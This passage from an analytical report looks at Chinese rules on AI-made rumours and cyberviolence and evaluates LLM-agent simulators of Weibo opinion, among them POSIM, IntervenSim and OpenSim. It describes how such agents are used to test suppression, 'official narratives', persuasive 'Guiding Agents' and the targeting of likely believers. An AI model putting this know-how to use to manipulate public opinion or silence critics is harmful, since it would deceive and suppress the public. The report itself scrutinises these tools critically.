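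The draft defines cyberviolence as concentrated or sustained online activity that infringes the rights of a person or organisation. This includes concentrated insults, defamatory rumours, exposure of personal information and persistent harassment. Under this definition, a thousand comments from a paid network could count as cyberviolence, though a single false post normally wouldn't.

Article 13, which deals directly with AI, would require platforms to apply the labelling rules, get better at tracing abusive content to its source, and report to the authorities when they found a risk of AI-made abuse. They would also have to put warning labels on content that posed a risk of abuse, stop recommending it, and recheck the identities of suspicious accounts.

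Article 31 bans methods including registering accounts in bulk, trading accounts illegally, manufacturing hot topics, manipulating the trending list and generating abuse with AI, but only when people use them to carry out cyberviolence. The article could cover a network that attacked the owner of the cosmetics company. It would not cover one that only praised a rival's cream, although other rules against fake traffic might.

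Zhu Wei, a law professor in Beijing, defends the draft as a move from punishing abuse afterwards to preventing it. He cited Liu Xuezhou, a 17-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after many users abused him online (Du, 2026, *Internet platforms violating rules may face fines up to 10 million yuan*). This is a strong argument for acting quickly, because a court ruling two years later can't help a teenager while he is receiving thousands of hostile messages.

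### Why removals don't measure success

The CAC also ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI in 2026. By early September it had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Its targets included false information, impersonation with swapped faces and voices, vulgar or violent content, and material harmful to minors. The CAC said Weibo and nine other named platforms had improved their detection systems and expanded their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices.

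OCPL puts daily video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million. The number of items removed in the whole campaign equals about 4% of one day's videos. Most of those videos presumably broke no rules, so the comparison doesn't prove that the campaign failed.

The bigger problem is that removals can rise even as more fakes stay online. If platforms remove 500,000 of one million fakes one year and one million of four million the next, removals double, but the number of fakes still online rises from 500,000 to three million. Removals would also rise if the CAC broadened its definition of misuse or platforms deleted more harmless posts by mistake.

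The totals from different campaigns are also hard to compare. In July, China Daily reported that a recent CAC crackdown had cleared more than six million items, more than the September figure. Yicai Global (2026) gives another count for short-video labelling, with 520,000 videos removed and 68,000 accounts penalised between January and May. Some posts may appear in more than one total.

To measure success, the CAC could have independent reviewers check a random sample of posts every month and estimate how many AI-made fakes remained online, how many people had seen fakes before they were removed, and how many removed posts were accurate. Yu says the labelling system has effectively narrowed the space for false information, but he offers no such measurement. The survey he cites found that 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% considered them effective as warnings, but it does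 not show how often fakes deceived people.

### When the rumour is true

Every countermeasure except labelling requires someone to decide what is true, and often nobody knows yet. "Rumour" can mean an invention, like the collapsing bridge, or a claim that the authorities haven't confirmed. In the norovirus case, the police checked and found no outbreak. Li Wenliang's warning about COVID-19 was also about an epidemic the authorities hadn't announced, and the police punished him for it even though he was right. A moderator who read each post on the day it appeared would have had little basis for treating them differently.

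The published cases show how widely the police apply the word "rumour". Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors* (2026) reports that in June 2026 they publicised penalties for two users who had spread claims about organ harvesting, including one that people posing as medical staff were abducting pedestrians. Such a story can cause panic or even attacks on real medical staff, so correcting it is in the public interest. The same month, Zheng reported that the cyber police had punished two people for trolling a village official over "gold" earrings. Cheap earrings prove nothing, but in 2008 users who examined photographs of the official Zhou Jiugeng's watch and cigarettes helped to expose him as corrupt. They were also speculating before any investigation had confirmed their suspicions.

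Yu replies that labels identify what is AI-made, who generated it and where it came from, without requiring anyone to decide whether it is true. This is a good defence of labelling, because a notice on the bridge video would have warned viewers without deleting anything, and it would have worked just as well on a fake that flattered the government.

But the identifier can also help the authorities trace a video to the service that generated it, which may have a log of the user. They could trace a fraudster this way, but also an employee who had disguised her voice with AI to expose her boss. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the group Human Rights in China, argues more generally that political requirements are increasingly part of how Chinese AI systems are designed and run.

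The authorities can also point to safeguards in the law. The administrative offence applies only to people who acted deliberately, and the criminal offence only to those who invented the information or knew it was false, so an honest mistake should not be punished. The draft cyberviolence law would require platforms to explain why they had restricted an account, review appeals and lift the restriction if an appeal succeeded.

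These safeguards depend on who applies them. The county police would investigate the woman's intentions at the request of the land bureau chief she had accused. The draft's definition of cyberviolence protects organisations as well as individuals and doesn't exclude government offices, so the land bureau might claim to be the victim of a concentrated attack. If Weibo then restricted her account, she would have to appeal under the draft's procedure to Weibo itself, which has more reason to fear the regulator than an unhappy user.

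## How Weibo opinion is simulated with language models

The county government in the villa case can answer the accusation only once. If it says nothing and people get angrier, it can't go back and test whether a statement on the first evening would have worked better. Other controversies are a poor guide because they differ in the rank of the accused, the strength of the evidence and whatever else is in the news. An experiment on the public would also be hard to justify, because officials would have to withhold information from some people or give them an answer they expected to fail, and nobody would have agreed to take part.

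Some Chinese researchers simulate controversies on an artificial version of Weibo. They take the kind of posts that opinion monitoring already collects, create simulated users based on the accounts that wrote them, and run the same dispute several times with different responses.

Earlier opinion models were much simpler. Epidemic-style models treat a rumour as an infection that people catch from those spreading it, and the spreaders eventually lose interest, all at average rates that the modeller sets. These models can produce a plausible rise and fall in attention, but an apology and an insult have the same effect unless the modeller changes the rates by hand. Rule-based models give each simulated user separate characteristics, such as an opinion between 0 and 1, and a fixed rule for changing it. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, for example, users average their opinions with those of acquaintances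 who already roughly agree with them. If a user at 0.2 has acquaintances at 0.3 and 0.9 and ignores anyone more than 0.2 away, the user moves to 0.25. A simulated user driven by a language model can instead process a post's text and write a reply, so the wording of an apology can matter even if nobody has turned it into a number. Simulations with language models need much more computing, and their behaviour is harder to predict.

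The idea of simulating public opinion predates the use of language models for it. In *Research on early warning and control of public opinion*, Wang, Gao and He (2021) proposed a "digital twin", a constantly updated computer copy of a controversy in which officials could test a strategy before carrying it out. Two of them worked at Xijing University in Xi'an and the third at NavInfo, a mapping company. Their demonstration mainly mapped where topics started and how they spread, and it had no simulated people who could read and answer an official statement.

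### How a POSIM user decides what to post

In March 2026, researchers at the Information Engineering University, a Chinese military university in Zhengzhou, released POSIM, short for Public Opinion Simulator. They built it around Weibo, and each simulated user stands for one real account. The program uses the account's profile and its posts from before the start of the simulation to work out four kinds of belief:

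- **Identity** covers who the user is and how they express themselves. It stays fixed.
- **Habits of thought** come from a ready-made list of traits and change slowly.
- **Opinions about the event** concern the people and organisations involved. A language model extracts them by conducting a structured interview based on the user's posts.
- **Emotions** are scores from 0 to 1 for happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust.

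POSIM follows a theory from philosophy in which people act on their beliefs, desires and intentions, and it calls a language model separately for each of the three. Suppose one simulated user represents a teacher in the county with the villa, and the woman's photograph appears in the teacher's feed.

1. **Beliefs.** The model receives the teacher's previous beliefs, the posts in the feed, any news and a record of what the teacher did earlier. It returns new opinions and emotion scores. Anger might rise from 0.3 to 0.7.
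2. **Desires.** The model lists the teacher's motives and rates each from very low to very high. The options for ordinary users include venting emotion, seeking justice, finding information and connecting with other people.
3. **Intentions.** The model chooses an action and a target. It can like a post, repost it with or without a remark, write a short or long comment, write a short or long post of its own, or do nothing. If it is going to write, it first settles on an emotion, a position, a style and a way of telling the story, and then produces the text.

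The developers split up the work because a language model that answers in a single step tends to write bland, neutral comments. Their instructions also push the model away from neutrality by telling it to take account of an ordinary user's confirmation bias, herd mentality and "emotion-first reasoning", and by offering styles such as mocking and aggressive. Some of the anger in a simulation therefore comes from the instructions rather than the event.

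Emotions fade unless something renews them. After each update, the program multiplies the scores by exp(−λΔt), where Δt is the time that has passed and λ sets how fast emotions fade. If λ were 0.1 per step, the teacher's anger would fall from 0.7 to 0.63 after one step and 0.26 after ten. At the end of each step, the program also updates each active user's emotions to reflect those of connected users, so angry friends can make the teacher angrier.

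Opinion leaders, media accounts and government accounts go through the same three calls with different role instructions. Government accounts, for example, post rarely, use formal language and usually wait until an event has become large.

### What the simulated users see

A simulated user receives ten recommended posts at a time, some from accounts the user follows and others from the public pool. The program scores each post by its similarity to the user's interests (weighted 0.3), its popularity (0.3) and its freshness (0.4). It leaves out posts the user has recently seen, fills a fifth of the places at random, and sometimes adds a trending topic.

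The table shows how this could work for two posts about the villa, using invented component scores. The last column changes the weights to 0.3 for similarity, 0.1 for popularity and 0.6 for freshness.

| Post | Similarity | Popularity | Freshness | Score with POSIM's weights | Score with the changed weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The woman's accusation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
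| The county's new statement | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The accusation comes first with POSIM's weights, but changing the weights puts the county's statement first without anyone deleting or labelling anything. Weibo's real formula is secret, so POSIM's formula is the developers' guess at how such a feed might work.

### When they post

Activity on Weibo comes in bursts, so it would be unrealistic to have the same number of users post every ten minutes. POSIM controls the timing with a Hawkes process, a formula in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use the same kind of formula for aftershocks. Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, apply it to chains of reposts on Twitter. The version with exponential fading is:

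rate = μ + Σ α·exp(−β(t − t_i))

Here t is the current time and t_i is the time of each earlier post. The background rate, μ, covers posts with outside causes, such as a news report. Each earlier post raises the rate by α, and this effect fades at speed β. Σ adds up the effects of all earlier posts.

If μ is 2 posts an hour, α is 0.8 and β is 1, a single post immediately raises the rate from 2 to 2.8 posts an hour. After an hour with no more posts, the rate falls to about 2.29.

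Each post directly leads to α/β further posts on average, which is 0.8 in this example. Those lead to another 0.64, then 0.512, and so on. Including the original, the total is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 posts. If α/β is 0.6, the total is 2.5, so making users a quarter less likely to respond halves the discussion. If α/β reaches 1, the expected total is infinite.

In POSIM, outside events raise activity more than users' own actions do, and for longer. An outside event, such as an official statement, raises the activity rate by 0.08, and its effect fades at a speed of 0.005. A simulated user's action raises the rate by 0.005, and its effect fades at a speed of 0.16. In total, an outside event adds 16 units of activity, roughly 500 times as much as a user's action, which adds about 0.03. These totals don't give the number of replies per post, because the program scales the rate up before deciding how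 many users to activate.

These settings activate about 3 users on average in a quiet ten-minute step and about 30 immediately after an outside event. The program draws the actual number at random, adjusts for the time of day and favours accounts that have been more active in the past. Any action those users take raises the activation rate for the next step.

### Replaying the same evening

POSIM gives an operator three ways to intervene:

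- **The event queue** delivers news to all the simulated users at a chosen time. An operator could schedule the county's statement for nine the next morning.
- **Control of single accounts** lets the operator direct a particular user. A popular blogger could answer the woman's post, for instance.
- **Platform policy** changes the artificial Weibo itself. The operator can alter the feed's weights, as in the last column of the table above, or limit how far some content travels.

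The program regularly saves the state of the whole simulation. The operator can load the state from the first evening and run it with the county staying silent, then load it again and run it with the county publishing the statement. Both runs start with the same users in the same mood, which isn't possible in real life.

The two runs can still differ by chance, because language models don't always give the same answer twice and POSIM randomly varies their settings so that the simulated users don't all sound alike. An operator would need to run each option several times to separate the effect of a response from chance. The developers have used saved states to compare ways of calming one real controversy and five possible company responses to another.

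Simulating a controversy takes little time or money. POSIM simulated 46 hours of one controversy in about three and a half hours, using 29 million tokens. At the 5 yuan per million tokens assumed earlier for paid posters, that would cost about 145 yuan. The simulation used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese language model well behind the best models of late 2026. An office that already had the posts could compare several responses overnight.

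### How well POSIM fits three real controversies

The developers tested POSIM on three Weibo controversies from 2025. The one closest to the villa case began in May, when people identified jewellery in a photograph of a public figure as a luxury item. The second was about a reported harassment incident in Wuhan University's library in 2023, which drew attention again after a court ruling in July 2025. The third began in September 2025, when an internet personality accused the restaurant chain Xibei of serving pre-made food.

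The developers collected 4.5 million records from almost 1.57 million users but kept only the 5,360 users, about one in 290, who had enough relevant posts for a profile. The simulations therefore represent unusually active users, not the much larger number who posted once or only read.

One test measured the correlation between activity over time in the simulation and in the real record. The correlation is 1 if the two curves have exactly the same shape. For comparison, the developers ran a rule-based model, without any language model, whose users chose actions according to their past habits.

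| Controversy | Users | Posts | Period simulated | Correlation, rule-based model | Correlation, POSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earring | 1,530 | 34,218 | 46 hours | 0.808 | 0.809 |
| Wuhan University | 1,843 | 51,647 | 190 hours | 0.681 | 0.750 |
| Xibei | 1,987 | 14,892 | 71 hours | 0.664 | 0.727 |

The language model made almost no difference to the timing in the earring case and helped somewhat in the other two. The Hawkes process, which sets how many users are active at each step, matters far more. When the developers removed it and activated the same number of users at every step, the correlation for the earring case fell from 0.809 to 0.235. The rule-based model probably did so well because it ran in the same artificial environment, with the same Hawkes process.

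The clock in turn relies on the event queue. In the Xibei simulation, the developers entered seven outside events, including a kitchen video, a temporary truce, a leaked screenshot of the founder's group chat and a wave of media commentary. An outside event has such a large effect in POSIM that its time in the queue largely determines when activity rises, although the developers describe the rises and falls as emerging spontaneously. Entering events this way is reasonable for replaying a past controversy, but an official using POSIM on the first evening of a new one wouldn't know about later events, such as a screenshot leaking on the third day.

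The language model improves the simulation of what users do, what they write and how they connect with one another. The next table compares five versions on the earring case. In "one direct call", a language model chose an action and wrote the text in a single step. In the version with reasoning, the model also worked through beliefs, desires and intentions, still in a single call.

| Version | Activity over time (higher is better) | Difference in mix of actions (lower is better) | Match in irrational language (higher is better) | Match in network structure (higher is better) |
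| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based model | 0.808 | 0.427 | No text | 0.479 |
| One direct call | 0.799 | 0.289 | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| One call with reasoning | 0.806 | 0.394 | 0.584 | 0.755 |
| Full POSIM | 0.809 | 0.193 | 0.790 | 0.895 |
| POSIM without the Hawkes clock | 0.235 | 0.177 | 0.787 | 0.822 |

The "mix of actions" is the balance between likes, reposts, comments and original posts. POSIM got closer to the real balance than the rule-based model on all three controversies. It also came closer than either single-call version to the real proportions of irrational, rational and neutral language. The program identifies irrational language by keywords, so this score shows that the simulated users used similar kinds of words to real users, not that they made similar arguments.

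The network results are good but less consistent. For Wuhan University, the rule-based model scored 0.869 for matching the network, slightly above POSIM's 0.850, and the single call with reasoning scored 0.941. POSIM was better there at reproducing how reposts spread. Its overall score for structure was lowest on the Xibei case. The developers attribute this partly to the event's longer duration, but duration can't be the whole explanation, because the Wuhan University simulation lasted more than twice as long and scored higher.

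POSIM beat the next-best version by an average of 5 points out of 100 on behaviour, 13 on content and 8.5 on structure across the three controversies and all the measures. Most of the behaviour gain came from the mix of actions. The content scores were compared only with those of other language-model versions, because the rule-based model produces no text. That comparison therefore supports the separate steps for beliefs, desires and intentions, but can't show how much better a language model is than rules.

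The developers also tested the system with one step removed at a time. Removing the desire step lowered the match in irrational language on the earring case from 0.790 to 0.682, the largest drop from any single removal. This suggests that a model told to give a user a motive, such as venting, writes more like an angry person than one that goes straight from opinion to comment.

A separate test of individual users is weaker evidence. The developers ran 500 simulated users for 12 rounds and had a language model grade their decisions. POSIM scored 4.64 out of 5 for consistency between thought and action, compared with 3.09 for a single call with reasoning and 1.47 for a direct call. But the developers instructed the grader to check whether the decision showed a complete chain from belief through desire and intention to action. POSIM records these steps separately, so its design had an advantage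 whether or not the resulting comments were more realistic.

The developers used the same timing and feed settings for all three controversies, which is better than tuning each one separately. But they adjusted those settings by repeated trials and then reported the fit to the same three events. Testing on a fourth controversy, left out until the settings were final, would have been fairer. None of these comparisons shows whether POSIM correctly predicts an intervention's effect. For this reason, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a simulation based on posts from X, checks an intervention's effect against a field experiment with people.

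*Research on Multiagent-Driven Networked Sentiment Regulation Mechanism and a Credible Simulation Framework* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system. The researchers give each simulated user an identity, a personality, a usual mood and reading habits, and test the system on two Weibo events. Their main measure is how quickly "sentiment entropy" changes. Entropy is high when many moods are equally common and zero when everyone feels the same. This measure can therefore show that the mood is shifting, but not whether people are calming down or all becoming furious.

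POSIM's "polarisation index" has the same problem because it also uses entropy. In the Xibei simulation it rose from 0.41 to 0.67, which the developers present as a sign of an echo chamber. But the index would reach its maximum of 1 if every user were angry with the restaurant, which most people would call agreement rather than polarisation.

### IntervenSim's crowds and source agents

*IntervenSim* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, April 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. Each simulated user represents a whole crowd, such as mathematics students, rather than an individual account. An average simulation needs only about ten simulated users.

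The program first identifies an event's country and subject, then looks up general groups that might be interested. A language model divides these into smaller groups and estimates how relevant the event is to each. In one example, master's students in mathematics score 0.91, undergraduates 0.85, spectators 0.72 and researchers 0.42. The program keeps every group that scores at least 0.7, along with a set number of the highest-scoring ones.

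Each crowd has an attitude towards the event, ranging from opposition to support. If a crowd encounters a discussion or an official action, a language model decides how its attitude changes. Otherwise the program averages the crowd's attitude with those of crowds that hold similar views, as in the Hegselmann–Krause model. The crowds can also choose how open they are to people who disagree, from keeping their own opinion to listening to everybody.

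The other participants are "source agents", which stand for governments, media, institutions and opinion leaders. At each step, a source agent can do nothing or choose one of five actions:

| Action | Definition in IntervenSim | How it might look in the villa case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibition | Restricts the event's visibility | The topic disappears from the trending list |
| Refutation | Counters misinformation | The county denies that the bureau chief owns the house |
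| Publicity | Gives the event more exposure | A state newspaper promotes the story |
| Response | Offers feedback from an institution or opinion leader | An official answers questions about the bureau chief's salary |
| Announcement | Issues a formal statement | The county suspends the bureau chief |

In POSIM, an operator normally decides when and how to intervene. In IntervenSim, a language model can make that choice based on the public mood, the event's visibility, the institution's goal and the perceived risk. The source agent then takes the crowds' reaction into account at the next step. According to its instructions, the agent is "responsible for managing public information flow", and publicity can direct attention towards "official narratives". This is close to the Party's idea of public opinion guidance, though the agent can also use prohibition. The instructions don't tell the agent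 to consider whether the accusation against the bureau chief is true.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that IntervenSim has no model of recommendation, ranking or moderation, so a prohibition can't lower a post in anyone's feed. The program includes the prohibition in the information it gives the simulated crowds, and the language model generates their reactions. This might suit a ban that everyone has heard about, but it poorly imitates Weibo's less visible methods, which work partly because users don't know that a post has been hidden.

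The researchers tested IntervenSim on real events from X, Reddit and Weibo, each with seven days of traffic figures. The events include a fire at a financial centre, spoiled pork in a school cafeteria and the prison sentence of a former national football coach. For two events, a student's disappearance in Myanmar and a plan to raise the retirement age, the recorded intervention was a prohibition.

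IntervenSim's estimates of views, likes, comments and shares were off by an average of 9.63%. That error is 41.6% smaller than the 16.48% of GA-S³, the previous best system, which several of the same researchers built. A third system, S³, simulated 1,000 individual users and was off by 68.66%, so simulating more people doesn't guarantee a better estimate.

The researchers also compared the shapes of the real and simulated traffic curves using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis to align the curves before measuring the gap between them. A peak that arrives slightly late therefore adds less error. By this measure, the error fell by 66.9%, from 13 million for GA-S³ to 4.3 million for IntervenSim. This is a threefold reduction, although the researchers call it an order of magnitude.

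The source agents account for a good part of the gain. Without them, the error in the engagement figures rose from 9.63% to 14.72%, a larger increase than from removing either the tailored crowds or the model of changing opinions. In the detailed case studies, however, the simulation introduced the authorities' interventions at their recorded times. A simulator given these times has a large advantage over one that has to predict them, and POSIM benefits in a similar way from its event queue.

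IntervenSim and POSIM are designed to reproduce different things, so these figures don't show which is more accurate. IntervenSim estimates total engagement over a week and runs in about eight minutes per event, but it can't identify which blogger changed the argument. POSIM can follow a single account through a dispute in ten-minute steps, but its published tests provide little evidence about the millions of people who read without posting.

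### Who builds and funds the simulators

POSIM's university trains officers for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Weiss and Green (2025) explain in *The PLA Goes Back to School* that the university was the main source of cyber specialists for the Strategic Support Force, which the military dissolved in 2024. Most of its graduates now go to the new Cyberspace Force, whose work includes cyber attack and defence. Since a reorganisation in May 2025, the Zhengzhou campus has concentrated on cryptography, network security and mathematical research.

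POSIM also received funding from the defence sector. Its developers thank the "National Defense Science and Technology Key Excellent Fund Project" for its support but do not state the amount or what the funder wanted.

A military grant makes military interest in the research likely, but it doesn't show that the armed forces use POSIM or plan to use it on the Chinese public. Weiss and Green list psychological warfare among the duties of a different branch, the Information Support Force, which has its own new university in Wuhan. The methods could also be used on foreign audiences, but the developers tested POSIM only on Weibo and say that its usefulness on other platforms and in other cultures needs further research.

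The developers say POSIM is exclusively for academic research. They also recommend it as a platform for "proactive strategy evaluation and evidence-based governance", so they evidently hope it will inform real decisions. They have published the source code, which lets outsiders check the design but also lets a monitoring company or propaganda office adapt it without asking them.

IntervenSim was developed mainly at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, a civilian university in Wuhan. One member of the team works at the Beijing Institute of Computer Technology and Applications. Zhang and colleagues name no funder, and their acknowledgements contain only placeholder text. They warn that others could misuse the system to find ways of amplifying, suppressing or reframing public attention, and say they don't intend it for governing real platforms. Neither team reports a trial with a government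 office or with Weibo.

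## What simulated interventions show and how far to trust them

In *POSIM*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used their simulator to compare ways of calming two of the Weibo controversies they had replayed. They changed how the simulated users think in the earring case, and what the restaurant chain Xibei told the simulated users in the restaurant case. They measured success mainly by the negative emotion ratio, the share of the users' expressed emotions that are negative. This measure doesn't establish whether officials should want to lower the ratio.

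### Priming users to be rational or empathetic

The developers loaded a saved state from shortly after a burst of activity and edited the habits of thought stored for 30%, 60% or all of the simulated users. Rational priming guided users to analyse the event from several perspectives, emotional regulation guided them to recognise and manage their feelings, and empathy priming encouraged them to understand the positions of the people involved. The developers changed nothing in the control run.

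| Priming | Users primed | Negative emotion ratio | Anger ratio | Emotional intensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (control) | 0% | 0.844 | 0.600 | 0.649 |
| Rational | 30% | 0.767 | 0.534 | 0.621 |
| Rational | 60% | 0.753 | 0.506 | 0.595 |
| Rational | 100% | 0.571 | 0.407 | 0.527 |
| Emotional regulation | 30% | 0.831 | 0.583 | 0.626 |
| Emotional regulation | 60% | 0.644 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
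| Emotional regulation | 100% | 0.572 | 0.481 | 0.573 |
| Empathy | 30% | 0.794 | 0.523 | 0.609 |
| Empathy | 60% | 0.806 | 0.535 | 0.617 |
| Empathy | 100% | 0.878 | 0.569 | 0.650 |

Rational priming of every simulated user cut the negative emotion ratio by about a third, and emotional regulation cut it by almost as much. But POSIM includes a user's habits of thought in the instructions it gives the language model. Before priming, the instructions for a "venting" user might have included the belief that harsh words feel good. The experiment therefore mostly shows that a language model writes calmer comments when told to be calm. A county government has no such direct control over what its residents think and can only publish an appeal for calm, which they may ignore or mock.

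The developers draw more attention to the empathy result. Priming meant to reduce hostility made the mood worse, which they call the "empathy paradox". They explain that empathetic users absorb other people's distress more strongly and pass it on. They also report that the empathy group wrote more short, emotional comments and used more irrational language than the control group.

The table supports a much narrower claim, that the negative emotion ratio exceeded the control only when the developers primed every user. When they primed 30% or 60% of users, the ratio was lower than in the control run. Anger was below the control at all three levels. With every user primed, emotional intensity was practically the same as in the control, at 0.650 compared with 0.649.

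If the anger ratio and the negative emotion ratio use the same total, the combined share of sadness, fear and disgust rose from 24.4% in the control run to 30.9% with full empathy priming. Someone who sympathises with a person under attack online may well feel sad, and the negative emotion ratio counts that sadness the same as anger. A government worried about hostility might even prefer the crowd primed for empathy.

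The difference could also be chance. Full empathy priming raised the ratio by 0.034, but the developers report only one figure for each condition, with no repeated runs or confidence intervals. Each run contains thousands of comments, but they aren't independent, because simulated users influence one another's moods. For this reason, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) treat a whole interacting group as a single observation in *Bias Cascade*.

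The other rows suggest how far off a single run might be. If primed and unprimed users didn't affect each other, priming 60% of them should move the ratio 60% of the way from the control ratio to the full-coverage ratio. For rational priming that would be 0.680, but the table has 0.753. For emotional regulation at 30% it would be 0.762, but the table has 0.831. These gaps of about 0.07 are twice the size of the supposed paradox. They may come from real interactions between the simulated users or from chance, and only repeated runs could distinguish the two. The developers could also test their explanation by switching off the spread of emotions between users and checking whether the effect disappears. For now, the idea that appeals to empathy can backfire is a hypothesis.

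### Five answers from a restaurant chain

In the other experiment, the developers started from a saved state before the Xibei controversy and ran it with five different company responses.

| Response | Negative emotion ratio | Anger ratio | Emotional intensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue with consumers | 0.744 | 0.612 | 0.598 |
| Early apology | 0.749 | 0.621 | 0.612 |
| Voluntary disclosure about pre-made food and safety | 0.773 | 0.658 | 0.645 |
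| What Xibei actually did | 0.792 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Silence | 0.831 | 0.714 | 0.702 |

The order is plausible and is the same on all three measures. But the measures come from the same runs, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The gap between dialogue and an early apology, 0.005, is far too small to justify choosing one over the other. The gap between dialogue and silence, 0.087, is more convincing, though it is also based on only one reported figure for each.

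The developers kept external events the same in all five runs. But if the founder had apologised on the first morning, he might never have written the group-chat messages that leaked, and newspapers would have had less to comment on. If those events stayed in the timeline, the simulation may underestimate the benefit of apologising early. It could also overestimate the benefit, since an apology might have encouraged journalists to look for more problems. The developers say their results confirm that silence is not the best choice, but a simulation can't confirm this about the real dispute, because Xibei did respond and so nobody saw what silence would have done.

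Zhang and colleagues, who built IntervenSim, compared the types and timing of official actions. In their simulations, consensus commonly followed announcements and refutations, while responses from institutions or opinion leaders often led to polarisation. Prohibition usually weakened people's attitudes, but excessive restriction could provoke a backlash. Restriction reduced negative discussion when imposed early but amplified it when imposed late.

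This contrast in timing rests mainly on two events, which differed in much more than the date of the restriction. The results were stable across three runs of each configuration, but that is little evidence that they are accurate, because the researchers had set the language model to give nearly the same answer every time.

### Predicting posts instead of minds

In October 2026, several of IntervenSim's developers challenged the kind of design that POSIM uses. In *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems*, Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can check what a simulated user supposedly believes between posts. People join an argument on Weibo, comment once and leave, and the platform records the comment but not what they thought before or after it.

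They prove a limit on what anyone can learn from such records. Suppose a teacher posts an angry comment about the villa on Monday and another on Wednesday. She may have stayed angry, or she may have calmed down on Tuesday and then got angry again. Both histories leave the same two comments, so a program that estimates whether her mood changed on Tuesday must give the same estimate for both. A definite "yes" or "no" would be completely wrong for one of them. The safest estimate is a probability of 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 in either case.

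The general result is:

worst-case squared error ≥ (Δ² / 4) × (1 − TV)

Δ is the difference between the true values in the two histories. TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the records distinguish the histories, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). In the teacher's case, Δ is 1 and TV is 0, so the limit is 0.25. Asking the teacher on Tuesday could lower this limit, but using a more powerful language model can't.

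This argument shows that POSIM's anger scores aren't measurements of real people, but the scores could still help POSIM predict what those people post.

The researchers' alternative, OpenSim, keeps a running record of the discussion but doesn't track what each user thinks from one step to the next. At each step, it forecasts the number of posts, picks users from a pool, and predicts the mix of positive, neutral and negative attitudes. A language model then writes four possible posts for each user. The program chooses among them mainly by how well each fits its own forecast of the mood over the next ten steps, adds the chosen posts to the record, and repeats the process.

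The researchers trained and tested OpenSim on 59 cases from Chinese social media containing about 1.2 million records, keeping seven cases on five topics for the final test. They measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when the simulated mix of attitudes matches the real one. The table gives averages over five small Qwen models.

| Simulator | What it receives about future participants | Average KL divergence |
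| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model answering directly | Who posts at each step | 3.57 |
| MF-LLM, which tracks a written summary of the group's mood | Who posts at each step | 1.58 |
| OpenSim with outside users | Nothing; it draws on 15,992 unrelated profiles | 1.58 |
| OpenSim with the event's own users | A pool of the people who took part | 1.03 |

With the event's own users, OpenSim's error was 71.2% lower than the direct model's and 35.0% lower than MF-LLM's, although both of those models were told who would post at each step. With outside users, OpenSim only matched MF-LLM, which is still an achievement without that advance information. The result for outside users is the better guide to practical forecasting, because an official early in a controversy doesn't know everyone who will eventually join it.

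### Apologies in Xi'an and Guilin

The OpenSim study tested interventions by running each case with the real outside message, without it, and with a message taking the opposite position. Three versions of the simulator identified the most common attitude correctly on 64% to 69% of days with the real message, 37% to 50% without it, and about 35% with its opposite. The simulator therefore responds to what a message says, but even with the real message it was wrong on about a third of the days. All these scores compare the simulation with what happened after the real message, so they can't show whether it was right about the opposite one.

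The Xi'an case began with a dispute on the metro. Officials stressed that a passenger had disrupted public order, while the public was angry about a security guard's conduct. When the researchers simulated an alternative notice that admitted improper handling, apologised to the passenger and promised an investigation and corrective measures, negative attitudes fell and neutral ones rose. Lifting limits on the topic's visibility had a similar effect, and neutral attitudes became slightly more common than negative ones.

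After a tourist in Guilin complained about dirty seats at a concert, the official tourism account blocked the tourist, and the official response that followed didn't satisfy the public. In a simulated alternative, officials unblocked and contacted the tourist, reported on cleaning inspections and offered a way to follow up. Negative attitudes fell substantially, and neutral ones became the largest group. Removing the original response from the simulation had little effect.

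The Guilin records also include automated accounts promoting a positive view, and attitudes in the real data moved from mostly negative to mostly positive. When the researchers replaced this promotion with neutral, verified information in the simulation, the discussion became mostly neutral. They don't say whether the automated accounts' posts count towards the positive share. If they do, the real shift may partly reflect the volume of those posts rather than a change in people's attitudes.

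Both cases favour answering a complaint over defending the institution, as the Chinese textbook on opinion monitoring also advises. But each alternative reply changed several things at once, so the tests can't separate the effect of an apology from that of a promised investigation. The simulated public also had only the officials' word that someone had inspected the seats, whereas real concertgoers could post photographs.

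### Software that looks for the best message

Other researchers have tried to automate the guidance. *Towards efficient optimization of multi-agent social simulation via large language models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds "Guiding Agents" to an artificial social network. These programs look up facts in outside sources and use them to write influential posts. The researchers report that a mixed deployment of these agents suppressed negative sentiment and reduced polarisation. Looking up facts should make the posts more accurate, but software that aims for influence could still choose true facts selectively. For example, an accurate post about the county's new school might draw attention away from the villa.

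Liu and colleagues simulated two Weibo events to compare fixed strategies with ones that adapt to the mood. They found a "pulse-rebound" pattern, which suggests that sentiment reacts to an intervention and then swings back. A government that measured the mood an hour after its statement could mistake the first reaction for a lasting change. Credible sources and well-timed responses appeared to help the simulated mood recover. Liu and colleagues say their simulation reproduces real data only "to a certain extent".

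A patent application from the University of Science and Technology of China goes further by choosing whom to influence as well as how. Zhang, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Social simulator cognitive intervention method and system*, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. **Build the network.** The system uses real users' connections and behaviour to create simulated users with similar roles.
2. **Find likely believers.** It estimates how likely each simulated user is to believe false information, based partly on the people connected to that user.
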